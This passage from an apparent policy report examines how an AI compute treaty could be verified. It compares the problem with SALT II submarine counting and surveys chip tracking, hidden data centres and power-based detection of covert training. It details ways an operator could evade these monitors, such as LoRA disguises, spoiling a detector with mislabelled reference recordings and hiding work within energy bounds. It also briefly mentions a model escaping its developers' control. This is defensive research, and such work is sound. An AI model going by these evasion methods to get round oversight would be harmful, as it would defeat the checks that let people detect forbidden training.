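Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are detectable if nobody tries to hide them. If a state does try, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think those at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The million or so unaccounted-for chips give a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is generous because those chips probably have many owners.

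A hidden cluster in this range could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in roughly one to ten months. But the size estimate is uncertain because, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a case very close to the submarine problem, in which a state tries to secretly train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 sealed steel pods on the seabed. Once the pods were in place, satellites would probably not detect their heat. A listening device would have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres of the pods to detect them, which would usually put it inside that state's territorial waters.

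The project would be much easier to notice during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the pods need similar hulls. The state would also need a power cable to the shore, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay one.

Repairs would be a serious problem too. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians could not walk over to a pod and replace a part. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would be more likely to use an underground site or an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff would attract little attention.

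Nuclear history gives reason to take undeclared sites seriously. Baker recounts that an early inspection system for civilian nuclear programmes focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement to stronger methods of finding hidden data centres, such as whistleblower programmes and intelligence work.

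### The closest match to a shipyard

For counting chips, advanced packaging is the closest equivalent to the submarine shipyard. Nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips pass through a few packaging plants, where they become finished products that an inspector could count and number. Earlier stages involve even fewer companies, but one lithography machine can help make many chips, and a wafer or memory stack could go into different products.

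Counting chips at a packaging plant differs from counting submarines in two large ways. Analysts cannot count chips at the plant from satellite images, so they need inspectors or trustworthy records, neither of which SALT II required for submarines. Submarines also had to return to port, which gave analysts another chance to count them. A chip may never pass through a known place again, so a counting error at the plant could last as long as the chip does.

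Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to stay concentrated in the coming years. That applies mainly to Nvidia's supply chain. For Huawei, memory is the better place to set an upper limit on production, but probably only until about 2028, when Chinese factories should be making much more of it.

Without inspectors, chips are easiest to locate while a large data centre is being built. This works only as long as a dangerous training run needs a large site. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need only 10,000 in about 27 months (17 to 47 months across their full range). The run would then fit in a building of about 10 MW, which is near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. More efficient chips would make this happen sooner.

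## How can anyone check what a declared data centre is computing?

In workload verification, an operator declares what its data centre is computing, and a verifier, such as a rival government or an international agency, checks that the declaration is true and complete. Even a correct count of the chips does not show what they are doing, just as a count of launch tubes did not show how many warheads a submarine carried. The same 100,000 chips could be answering customers' questions or training a model that a cap forbids.

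*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort. Researchers have since tested some of the methods, mostly on one chip at a time.

### Snapshots of a model in training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips keep traces of the models they train. (Chinchilla is a language model that the company DeepMind presented in 2022.) A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide its weights, another word for its parameters, among many chips. Shavit's system would use those weights as evidence:

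1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) pauses the chip and copies the weights it holds to the operator's storage.
2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy and saves it where the operator cannot alter it. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string.
3. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
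4. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask the operator for the transcript behind each one.
5. The two sides check that training according to the transcript would really produce the saved weights.

The snapshots must come at random moments, or an operator could load harmless weights just before each one. The last step, repeating the training to check it, is the hardest. Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier would repeat only randomly chosen stretches. Even an honest repeat rarely gives exactly the same weights, because small rounding differences build up, so the verifier has to accept near matches. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might fake a transcript of training that never happened, and they list tests for such fakes among the unsolved research problems.

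Inspectors would not need to visit every chip. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and an operator with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model to twice that. Only snapshots from after the run passed the limit are incriminating. At full speed, the second 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 3,800 chips for 30 days. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one, or about 3.6% of all the operator's chips. Then:

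*chance of missing the run = (1 − 0.036)<sup>chips inspected</sup>*

Inspecting 63 chips that month reduces this chance to 10%. The table gives Shavit's figures for how many chips to inspect each year for a 90% chance of detection.

| Limit on one run, in operations | If the operator has 100,000 H100s | If the world has 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> (GPT-3, from 2020) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
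| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit also estimated that if the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere would take 232,000 inspections a year. That would require 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, had about 280 inspectors in 2021. For 20 million chips of that speed, close to the number Epoch AI has since counted, the same formula gives about 460 inspectors. That is still a small agency for an industry that spends billions on a single data centre.

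The proposal had two large gaps. Many chips already sold lack the security features to run trustworthy firmware. Operators also use chips for work unrelated to AI, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for the firmware to identify which jobs to record. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and an operator could train AI models on those.

### Six layers of checks

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues built on this work and looked for ways to back up each check with others. They divided verification into four tasks. A verifier must confirm that declared work took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large group of chips went undeclared. For work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, they described six "layers" of verification, each meant to cover all four tasks.

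| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and sign traces of what they compute | Shows code and data directly | Hackers can probably defeat existing features | Needs research |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips | Needs research |
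| Physical sensors | Sensors estimate the total work done, and trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Could be added to existing chips | Needs new sensors and separate trusted computers | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Little preparation needed |
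| Staff interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistent accounts | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie | Little preparation needed |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | May work without the other side's consent | Third parties cannot easily check the findings | Precedents exist |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expected that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until research had progressed substantially. The other three layers are less independent than they appear in the table, because a government that can keep a project's staff loyal or frightened weakens all three at once.

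### Security features inside the chip

Two existing features could do much of what Shavit wanted. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could keep the records. Confidential computing lets two parties send encrypted data to a chip that will run only a program both have read in advance. The chip then signs the result to prove that it came from that program. A chip with both features could certify that a particular model came from particular code and data. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced versions of confidential computing.

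These features have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of such features. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw once the chip is made. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Nvidia shipped about that many chips to data centres in 2023 alone.

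A rival state would also have to trust the chip's maker. The Chinese government would suspect a recording feature designed by Nvidia, and the US government would suspect one designed by Huawei. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They expect a new feature would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

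They see a quicker route in devices separate from the AI chips. Such a device does not need to be fast, so a factory with older equipment can make it, and both sides can inspect the design or even manufacture it together. They thought a focused effort might produce one in several months. That now looks optimistic, because researchers were still designing one such device a year later.

Separate devices raise the same problem of trust, but less severely. An operator might fear that a verifier's sensor is also spying on it, and the verifier might fear that the operator has tampered with the sensor. Baker and colleagues suggest using one simple, published design for all parties and taking apart a random sample of the devices. The operator would limit what each device can transmit, and the verifier would seal the device in a case that shows any attempt to open it.

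### A recorder on the data centre's connections

Chips that train one model together constantly exchange data over the data centre's internal network. A tap on that network would capture the numbers that make up the model, which are the operator's most valuable secret. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less intrusive device that sits on the connections between the data centre and the outside world.

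Their device would first remove opportunities for hidden messages in each packet of data, by replacing numbers in the header that the operator could choose freely and by evening out the packet's timing. It would then send a hash of the contents to the verifier, while the operator kept the contents. Later the verifier would select some of the hashes, and the operator would have to deliver the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would repeat the declared work and check that it produced the same data.

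The design does not require the operator and the verifier to trust the same processor. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. The two sides also generate the replacement header numbers jointly, so neither can choose them.

The number of checks needed does not depend on the amount of traffic. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>). Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus comparatively cheap parts. Storage would probably cost more, since the operator has to keep everything the data centre sends and receives for as long as the treaty requires.

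The device could not detect a secret training run in progress. It would make the finished model hard to send out through the cables, but guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying it out on a disk. This would help against a developer who wanted to sell the model elsewhere, but less against a government content to use it inside the data centre, if the model's answers could pass for declared work.

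Repeating the declared work is also difficult, because a language model can give slightly different answers to the same question on different runs. An operator could hide information in those differences unless the verifier can reproduce the answers closely.

### Telling training from serving users

Unlike serving, training regularly updates the model's weights. Each update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power use dips briefly. In 2026, researchers tried to recognise training from patterns like this.

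Chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use and similar readings about once a second. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) trained a program to classify these readings, using 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Collecting the readings did not measurably slow the chips, and it did not reveal the AI model or its data. But the operator's software reports the readings and could replay old ones while the chip did something else. The method is therefore reliable only if someone first makes the readings tamper-proof.

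A verifier can avoid that problem by using its own probe. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They then recorded training disguised in four ways, including by slowing it down and by mixing in decoy questions. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

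The disguise that was hardest to detect in both studies used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The operator hides short training updates among ordinary questions. LoRA can adapt an existing model, but it gives a developer much less freedom than full training, so it is a bigger problem for rules on fine-tuning than for a cap on the largest runs.

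Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but checked only whether a chip was doing its declared work. Kimpson trained the detector on recordings of an idle chip and of a chip serving a model, and it raised an alarm at anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 short episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds.

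*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single meter on a building's electricity supply, because a treaty might not allow a probe on every chip. In a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with it. The paper presents a program that follows this rhythm even as its pace changes, but tests the program only on simulated data.

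| Study | What it monitored | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings | 98.2% correct, with 3.1% false alarms | About 43% of training caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 97% correct | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra test for the update |
| Kimpson | Current into one chip | At least 99.9% of training caught, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes caught, if the reference recordings were honest |
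| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole data centre | At least 96% caught, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs within a day |

The best way to disguise training from the building's meter was to vary the amount of work in each training step. In small experiments, a developer who did this needed 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model. At that rate, a developer cheating on a cap would need about two to four times as much hidden computing for the same gain.

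Kimpson's detector depends on honest recordings of the declared work, and inspectors would have to make them on the operator's own chips. Kimpson set the alarm level with 340 five-second recordings. Adding just 18 recordings of training made the detector miss the best-hidden training run completely. It still raised no alarms on permitted work, so a verifier would assume that all was well. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training they have started themselves. This training must closely resemble the best-hidden runs, because the spoiled detector still recognised ordinary training.

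False alarms would also multiply at full scale. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip, but 100,000 chips at that rate would produce about 11,000 an hour. A verifier would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once, and no one has tested that. Kimpson's experiments used a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models.

Reinforcement learning may be a bigger problem for verifiers than any deliberate disguise, because generating attempts at a task uses a chip in nearly the same way as answering customers. A developer could generate the attempts on one set of chips and update the model on another, much smaller set. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of training, but not reinforcement learning. To detect it, a verifier would probably need to know where the generated text went, which a power meter cannot show.

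### How much work a power meter can miss

A cap on operations also requires estimating how much computing took place. Every operation uses energy, but the electricity supply doesn't set a firm limit on the number of operations, because the energy each one uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed, all of which the operator controls.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips. A 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. A hidden 8-bit operation could take as little as 0.51. An operator could declare work that appears to need 2.19 picojoules per operation, run it with cheaper data at 1.10, and spend the difference on about two hidden operations. In general:

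*hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in background energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation*

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Under both limits, the most work that could be hidden is 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format, which is possible because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as operations in that format. A real cheater may not be able to reach this upper bound, but in a test the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of a chip's capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used.

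A verifier could lower the bound to 0.34 by re-running the declared work and measuring the energy it needs, but only if the verifier also knew the chip's clock speed during the original work. No available method can establish that speed if the operator doesn't cooperate, so in that case the bound stays at about one.

Kimpson and colleagues lowered the bound to 0.059 by also assuming that the hidden work resembles that of a real language model and that the chip never cools down. Even that would leave room for serious cheating at a large site. If the same fraction held for 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which nobody has shown, the operator could hide 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 20 days. Power measurements are therefore much better for detecting training than for measuring how much computing a site has done.

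### Inspectors, cameras and staff

These devices work only if someone confirms that they are properly installed and that no cable or chip bypasses them. Inspectors could do this by reading serial numbers, tracing cables and looking for signs of tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data-centre inspections as ready for use but labour-intensive. Cameras in tamper-evident cases could watch the same equipment between visits, but neither inspectors nor cameras could show what a chip is calculating.

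The most demanding proposals combine short-notice visits, hardware checks, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that this combination is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Staff may know things no sensor can detect, such as the purpose of a training run. A large secret run would need engineers to prepare data, repair failures and test the model, and any of them might talk. But a state could choose a few trusted people and threaten them or their families. Harack and colleagues think states could set up interviews and similar checks quickly, but should not make an agreement depend on them alone. Interviews could also be abused, especially if governments add lie-detection technology.

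### Checking a model without seeing it

An operator would not hand its model to a rival, and a verifier would not accept the operator's word. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The arrangement that Harack and colleagues describe relies on a neutral data centre, which the parties would build and guard together:

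1. While the declared work runs, trusted hardware at the operator's site sends the verifier hashes of the code, weights and data.
2. The operator later sends the actual files, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
3. Computers there calculate the hashes again, which reveals any substituted or altered file.
4. The computers run the verifier's tests on the files.
5. Only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the building.

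To check a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for example, the computers could calculate the total from the files and re-run a few stretches of the training. The verifier would learn whether the run was under the cap but would never see the model, its code or any customer's messages.

The hashes in the first step could come from confidential computing in the AI chips or from recorders on the network. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the whole scheme.

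The neutral data centre must give the verifier results it can trust and assure the operator that nothing but those results gets out. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and guards the computers, while the operator controls the room around them, searches people as they leave and blocks radio signals. The verifier could keep some test questions secret so that the operator can't prepare a model to pass them. The operator can accept this if the answer is only one word long, because one word cannot carry a model's weights.

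Parts of this already work between cooperative parties. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot is good evidence that the procedure is practical. However, it used existing confidential computing, which Baker and colleagues expect a capable attacker could break, so it is little evidence that the procedure would withstand a hostile intelligence service.

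Harack and colleagues write that a realistic plan for the neutral data centre still has to be researched. Hashes show only that the files in the neutral data centre match those in the declaration. The operator could still run a second, undeclared job on the same chips, so the verifier also needs taps, meters or inspectors to rule that out.

Military computing would be the hardest to include, because a government may not want a rival to know even where its data centres are. Harack and colleagues propose research into data centres built in shipping containers, which the owner could move to a secret location after inspectors had checked them. The containers could be counted before they were hidden, as submarines could be before they left port, but unlike a submarine, each container would need a trustworthy monitor inside for as long as it stayed hidden.

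## How much undetected cheating could a limit tolerate?

No monitoring method catches every violation, whether it uses satellites over Severodvinsk or current sensors on chips. Before accepting a limit, a government has to decide how large a violation it could miss without serious harm. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect any violation larger than that. In 1979, one of the main arguments over SALT II was whether it met this standard.

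### The double bind

President Nixon used the phrase "adequate verification" in his instructions to the SALT delegation, and Congress wrote it into law in 1977. *The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations took it to mean that American intelligence had to detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, early enough for the United States to respond effectively.

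Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, argued that the Soviet Union was in a "double bind". Cheating small enough to stay hidden would not be worth the political risk, and American intelligence would notice anything large enough to affect the military balance. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, likewise argued in Scientific American's *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* that the United States had ample means to detect any Soviet attempt to gain a significant military advantage by violating the treaty.

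By this standard, the treaty's supporters could concede a good deal of undetected cheating. The Mershon Center paper by Milburn and Watman accepted, to be cautious, that the Soviet Union might hide 100 extra ICBMs of an existing type, more than 4% of the 2,250 launchers and bombers the treaty allowed. Sloss (1978), in *SALT Two*, thought that limits as much as 25% below those of the 1974 Vladivostok framework would have made little strategic difference. Sloss meant lower limits for both countries, so this did not imply that one of them could safely hide 600 launchers. But it does show that a few dozen launchers mattered little to people who thought this way.

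They thought this way because each side had far more warheads than it needed to retaliate. One more Soviet submarine would not have helped the Soviet navy find the American submarines that could fire back.

### The critics

Some critics objected that the standard excused small violations. They feared that a government that ignored minor cheating would lose credibility when it complained about serious violations. One senator told Brown that Mrs Brown would be suspicious of a husband who said he had been "adequately faithful". SIPRI replies that the senator compared a standard of behaviour with a standard for monitoring it. Monitoring every minor provision closely would also produce more false alarms.

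Amrom Katz, a former head of the verification section of the US arms control agency, was more sceptical still. He remarked that the Americans had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. As SIPRI points out, this is true by definition, so no evidence could count for or against it. Even a verifier who can prove that a particular violation took place cannot prove that there are no others.

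One of Katz's better arguments was that American intelligence had succeeded partly because the Soviets "don't make things impossible". That left open how well it would do if they seriously tried to hide missiles. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence similarly warned that its confidence in the counts depended on existing Soviet practices.

Moss (1979), in *After SALT-2 Pact Can America Keep Tabs on Russian Violations?*, described Katz's work and asked whether Washington would tear up the treaty, or even tell the public, if it found a violation. Even a violation found in good time can do harm if nobody acts on it. By 1979 the United States had acted on its concerns by raising eight questions in the Standing Consultative Commission, but none of those cases was serious enough to show whether it would give up a treaty.

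The Reagan administration later replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, and wanted rules that would also prevent ambiguous situations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written in 1987 from the critics' side, says doubts about verification played a crucial part in the failure of SALT II, although Carter asked the Senate for a delay because of the invasion of Afghanistan.

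### The lost stations in Iran

In early 1979, a few months before the treaty was ready to sign, the United States lost its monitoring stations in Iran because of the Iranian revolution. Radar and listening equipment there had tracked Soviet test missiles at low altitude, soon after launch. Similar stations in Turkey were older and farther away, and missed some of this data.

Bennett and Kupperman disagreed about how much the loss mattered. Bennett thought the remaining equipment could make up for most of it. Satellites could still measure a test missile's dimensions, and a radar in the Aleutian Islands tracked the falling warheads, which let analysts calculate throw-weight. The United States could also send U-2 aircraft or small rockets to observe tests, and eventually put more listening satellites into orbit. Kupperman replied that the country had lost nearly all its ability to check important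 aspects of missile performance, including throw-weight, and that these stopgaps could not replace the stations. He added that Turkey would not let U-2s use its airspace without Soviet permission.

Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, had withheld judgement on the treaty partly because of the stations. He told the Senate in July that experts in Washington had since briefed him, and that he was now satisfied no militarily significant violation could escape detection. His testimony, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), carries some weight because he had been openly undecided, but the briefings were secret, so outsiders could not judge the evidence.

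Kupperman probably had the stronger case on missile performance. Rough estimates of throw-weight would have been little use for checking the 5% limit on changes to an ICBM. But the stations had little to do with counting launchers. Analysts counting the submarines that had left Severodvinsk needed photographs, which the revolution in Iran did not affect.

### When one failure defeats every stage

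Kupperman also mentioned that the Soviet Union had obtained the technical manual for the KH-11, America's most advanced photographic satellite. He said Moscow now knew what the satellites could see on each pass. Milburn and Watman got their 6% chance of escape by multiplying a 50% chance at each of four stages. The manual matters for that estimate because a government that knows how to avoid a satellite can use that knowledge at several stages.

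To allow for this, let *c* be the chance of a common failure, meaning one that blinds the observer at all four stages. Then:

*chance of escape = c + (1 − c) × 0.5<sup>4</sup>*

If *c* is 20%, the chance of escape is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.0625, or 25%, about four times the original figure. The table shows the chance of escape for other values of *c*, and for an observer with a 90% chance of detection at each stage.

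| Chance of a common failure | Chance of escape, with 50% detection at each stage | Chance of escape, with 90% detection at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 11% | 5% |
| 10% | 16% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 40% | 44% | 40% |

However good the sensors are, the chance that cheating goes undetected can't fall below the chance of a single failure that makes them all miss it. Spending more on the same kind of satellite would therefore help less than adding a source that fails for different reasons, such as an informant in the shipyard.

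Nobody measured the chance of a common failure in 1979, so 20% is only an illustration. The chance was probably lower for submarines. Milburn and Watman thought a major new weapon needed at least ten years from research to deployment, and a deception would have had to keep working for years as satellites changed. The United States also tracked missile tests by radar, and its navy listened for new submarines at sea. Even a cheater with a 25% chance of escape would have a 75% chance of being caught. SIPRI notes that, for secret nuclear tests, some analysts would demand a 90% chance of detection, while others think 30% might be enough to deter a government.

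It is easier to imagine several detection methods failing together for AI chips. Suppose a government bought chips before a treaty began and installed them in an existing factory building. Production records, new sales records and satellite searches for construction sites would all miss them, because the chips and the building predated the treaty. If the only remaining risk was a 50% chance that a staff member would talk, the government would have a 50% chance of escaping detection.

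### One submarine and 1% of the chips

The sixteen tubes on a single missed submarine would have equaled 1.7% of the 950 submarine launchers the Soviet Union declared. The American estimate in 1975 was too low by about this much, and the mistake had no military consequences.

A similar share of the world's AI chips could do far more. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so 1% would be 200,000. If each sustained 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, together they would perform 8 × 10<sup>19</sup>:

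*10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (8 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 1.25 million seconds, or 14.5 days*

A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take 35 hours, and one of 10<sup>27</sup> would take 145 days. These times depend on how well the developer uses the chips. An H100's rated speed with 8-bit numbers is 1,979 trillion operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A developer who trained entirely in that format at 40% utilisation would need about a week for 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the hidden equipment worked half as well as assumed in the main calculation, the same run would take 29 days.

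Hiding 200,000 chips would be difficult, since that is twice the size of the largest hidden facility that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out. Based on the power figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the chips would need about 260 MW. The paper notes that some aircraft carriers' reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might generate the electricity in secret. It also reports that the amount of work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing power would need only about 63 MW in three years.

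Nuclear analysts also found that a small percentage could represent many weapons. One proposal for ending the production of nuclear explosives would have considered verification adequate if inspectors could detect secret production above 1% of the American stockpile per year. SIPRI calculates that 1% was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. A thousand more weapons might not have changed the military balance much, but Brown doubted that a president could defend such a standard in public.

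For submarine launchers, the percentage was a reasonable guide because their military value depended on the size of the other side's forces. A training run, however, needs a certain number of operations, regardless of what share of the world's chips performs them. A 1% tolerance would also allow more hidden chips as the stock grew. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total above 15 million H100-equivalents, so 1% was then about 150,000. Negotiators would do better to set the tolerance as a number of chips and lower it as training methods improve.

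### What the cap protects against

The harm from a secret training run depends on why the parties adopted the cap. They might fear that a model could itself cause a catastrophe, perhaps by escaping its developers' control or helping someone make a biological weapon. In that case, even one run above the dangerous level could defeat the purpose of the cap, so the tolerable number of undetected runs is close to zero. Training a second dangerous model in response would add to the danger.

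The violation would also be hard to undo. When the Soviet Union was late in dismantling 41 missile launchers, the United States could insist that it finish and then check by satellite. But the owner of a forbidden model can copy it onto disks in a few hours, and nobody else could be sure that every copy was gone.

The parties might instead mainly fear falling behind a rival. A secret run would then matter only if it overtook the declared projects. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind, one of the largest AI developers, had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A hidden cluster of 200,000 would be 8% to 20% of that and would probably stay behind in an open race.

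A cap changes this comparison because it holds back the declared projects. If they stop at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the hidden cluster could train a model with 10<sup>27</sup> in 145 days. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, the declared projects would need about 27 months to produce an equally good model within the cap. The cheater would gain much less if the declared projects had started with a large lead. For example, if they already had models trained with 10<sup>27</sup> operations and the cap were set there, the hidden cluster would need 145 days to catch up, assuming its methods were as good.

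The honest side's ability to respond also depends on the type of cap. Under a limit on training runs, it would keep its chips. If the agreement collapsed, a developer with a million H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 29 days. Under a limit on the number of chips, the honest side might first have to buy more and build data centers for them. Governments that mainly feared falling behind could therefore tolerate slower detection under a limit on runs. But those idle chips would also make it easier for either side to abandon the agreement suddenly.

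### How much warning there would be

The United States had years of warning about new Soviet submarines, so a four-month delay in confirming the third Typhoon did no harm. In four months, however, 200,000 hidden chips could complete eight runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations each.

For AI, most of the warning would have to come before training started, while the cheater was collecting chips and preparing a site, which took Huawei 20 months at Horinger. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a treaty could stop new chips from being diverted, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only when the treaty began. But if they missed a working cluster in that first search, there would be no later construction or deliveries to reveal it. The initial inventory would therefore matter more than any later check.

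Baker describes how the IAEA quantifies warning time. The agency defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount needed for one weapon, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It then inspects often enough to notice a loss before anyone could finish building the weapon. Inspections are usually every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection. Critics think a weapon could require only an eighth to a half of the official quantities, and that modern enrichment is too fast for the inspection schedule.

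An agency for AI could make the same kind of calculation. The table shows how many H100s, at 40% utilisation, would be enough to complete a forbidden run between two visits.

| Time between visits | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9,600 | 96,000 | 960,000 |
| 90 days | 3,200 | 32,000 | 320,000 |
| 1 year | 790 | 7,900 | 79,000 |

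Inspectors who visited a declared site every month could catch a smaller group of chips partway through a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only if they could recognise the run, which is hard with today's methods. A hidden site would get no visits, so a few thousand chips could complete the same run by taking longer.

The numbers in the table would also have to fall as training methods improved, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did twenty years ago.

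### Baker's case for qualified optimism

Baker compared verifying rules on AI with more than fifty years of nuclear verification and concluded in 2023 that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those states had already managed. This conclusion applies only to rules on training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, where inspectors would check compliance using mechanisms built into the chips. It does not address whether governments would want such rules.

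To prepare, researchers must develop affordable chip checks that protect secrets and resist attack. Governments must also set up an early, incomplete verification system, with enough legal authority and practical experience to close its gaps quickly once governments have the political will.

Baker then looks for a nuclear precedent for each likely objection to verification. Operators may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. Operators may not want foreigners near secret equipment, but states have allowed inspectors and cameras near sensitive uranium centrifuges. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

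The lack of legal precedent is also an obstacle, but the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspectors began with research reactors, then covered all declared nuclear facilities, and in the 1990s gained wider powers to look for undeclared ones. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system for each of three kinds of agreement: those that stop the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Russian forces, or ban nuclear tests.

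That record contains few real tests, as Baker acknowledges. Neither superpower is known to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than a ratified treaty allowed. Iran is the only known case of a state apparently pursuing nuclear weapons under the IAEA's strongest agreements, and inspectors did find evidence of undeclared activities there. But for 2021 the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with such agreements had undeclared activities.

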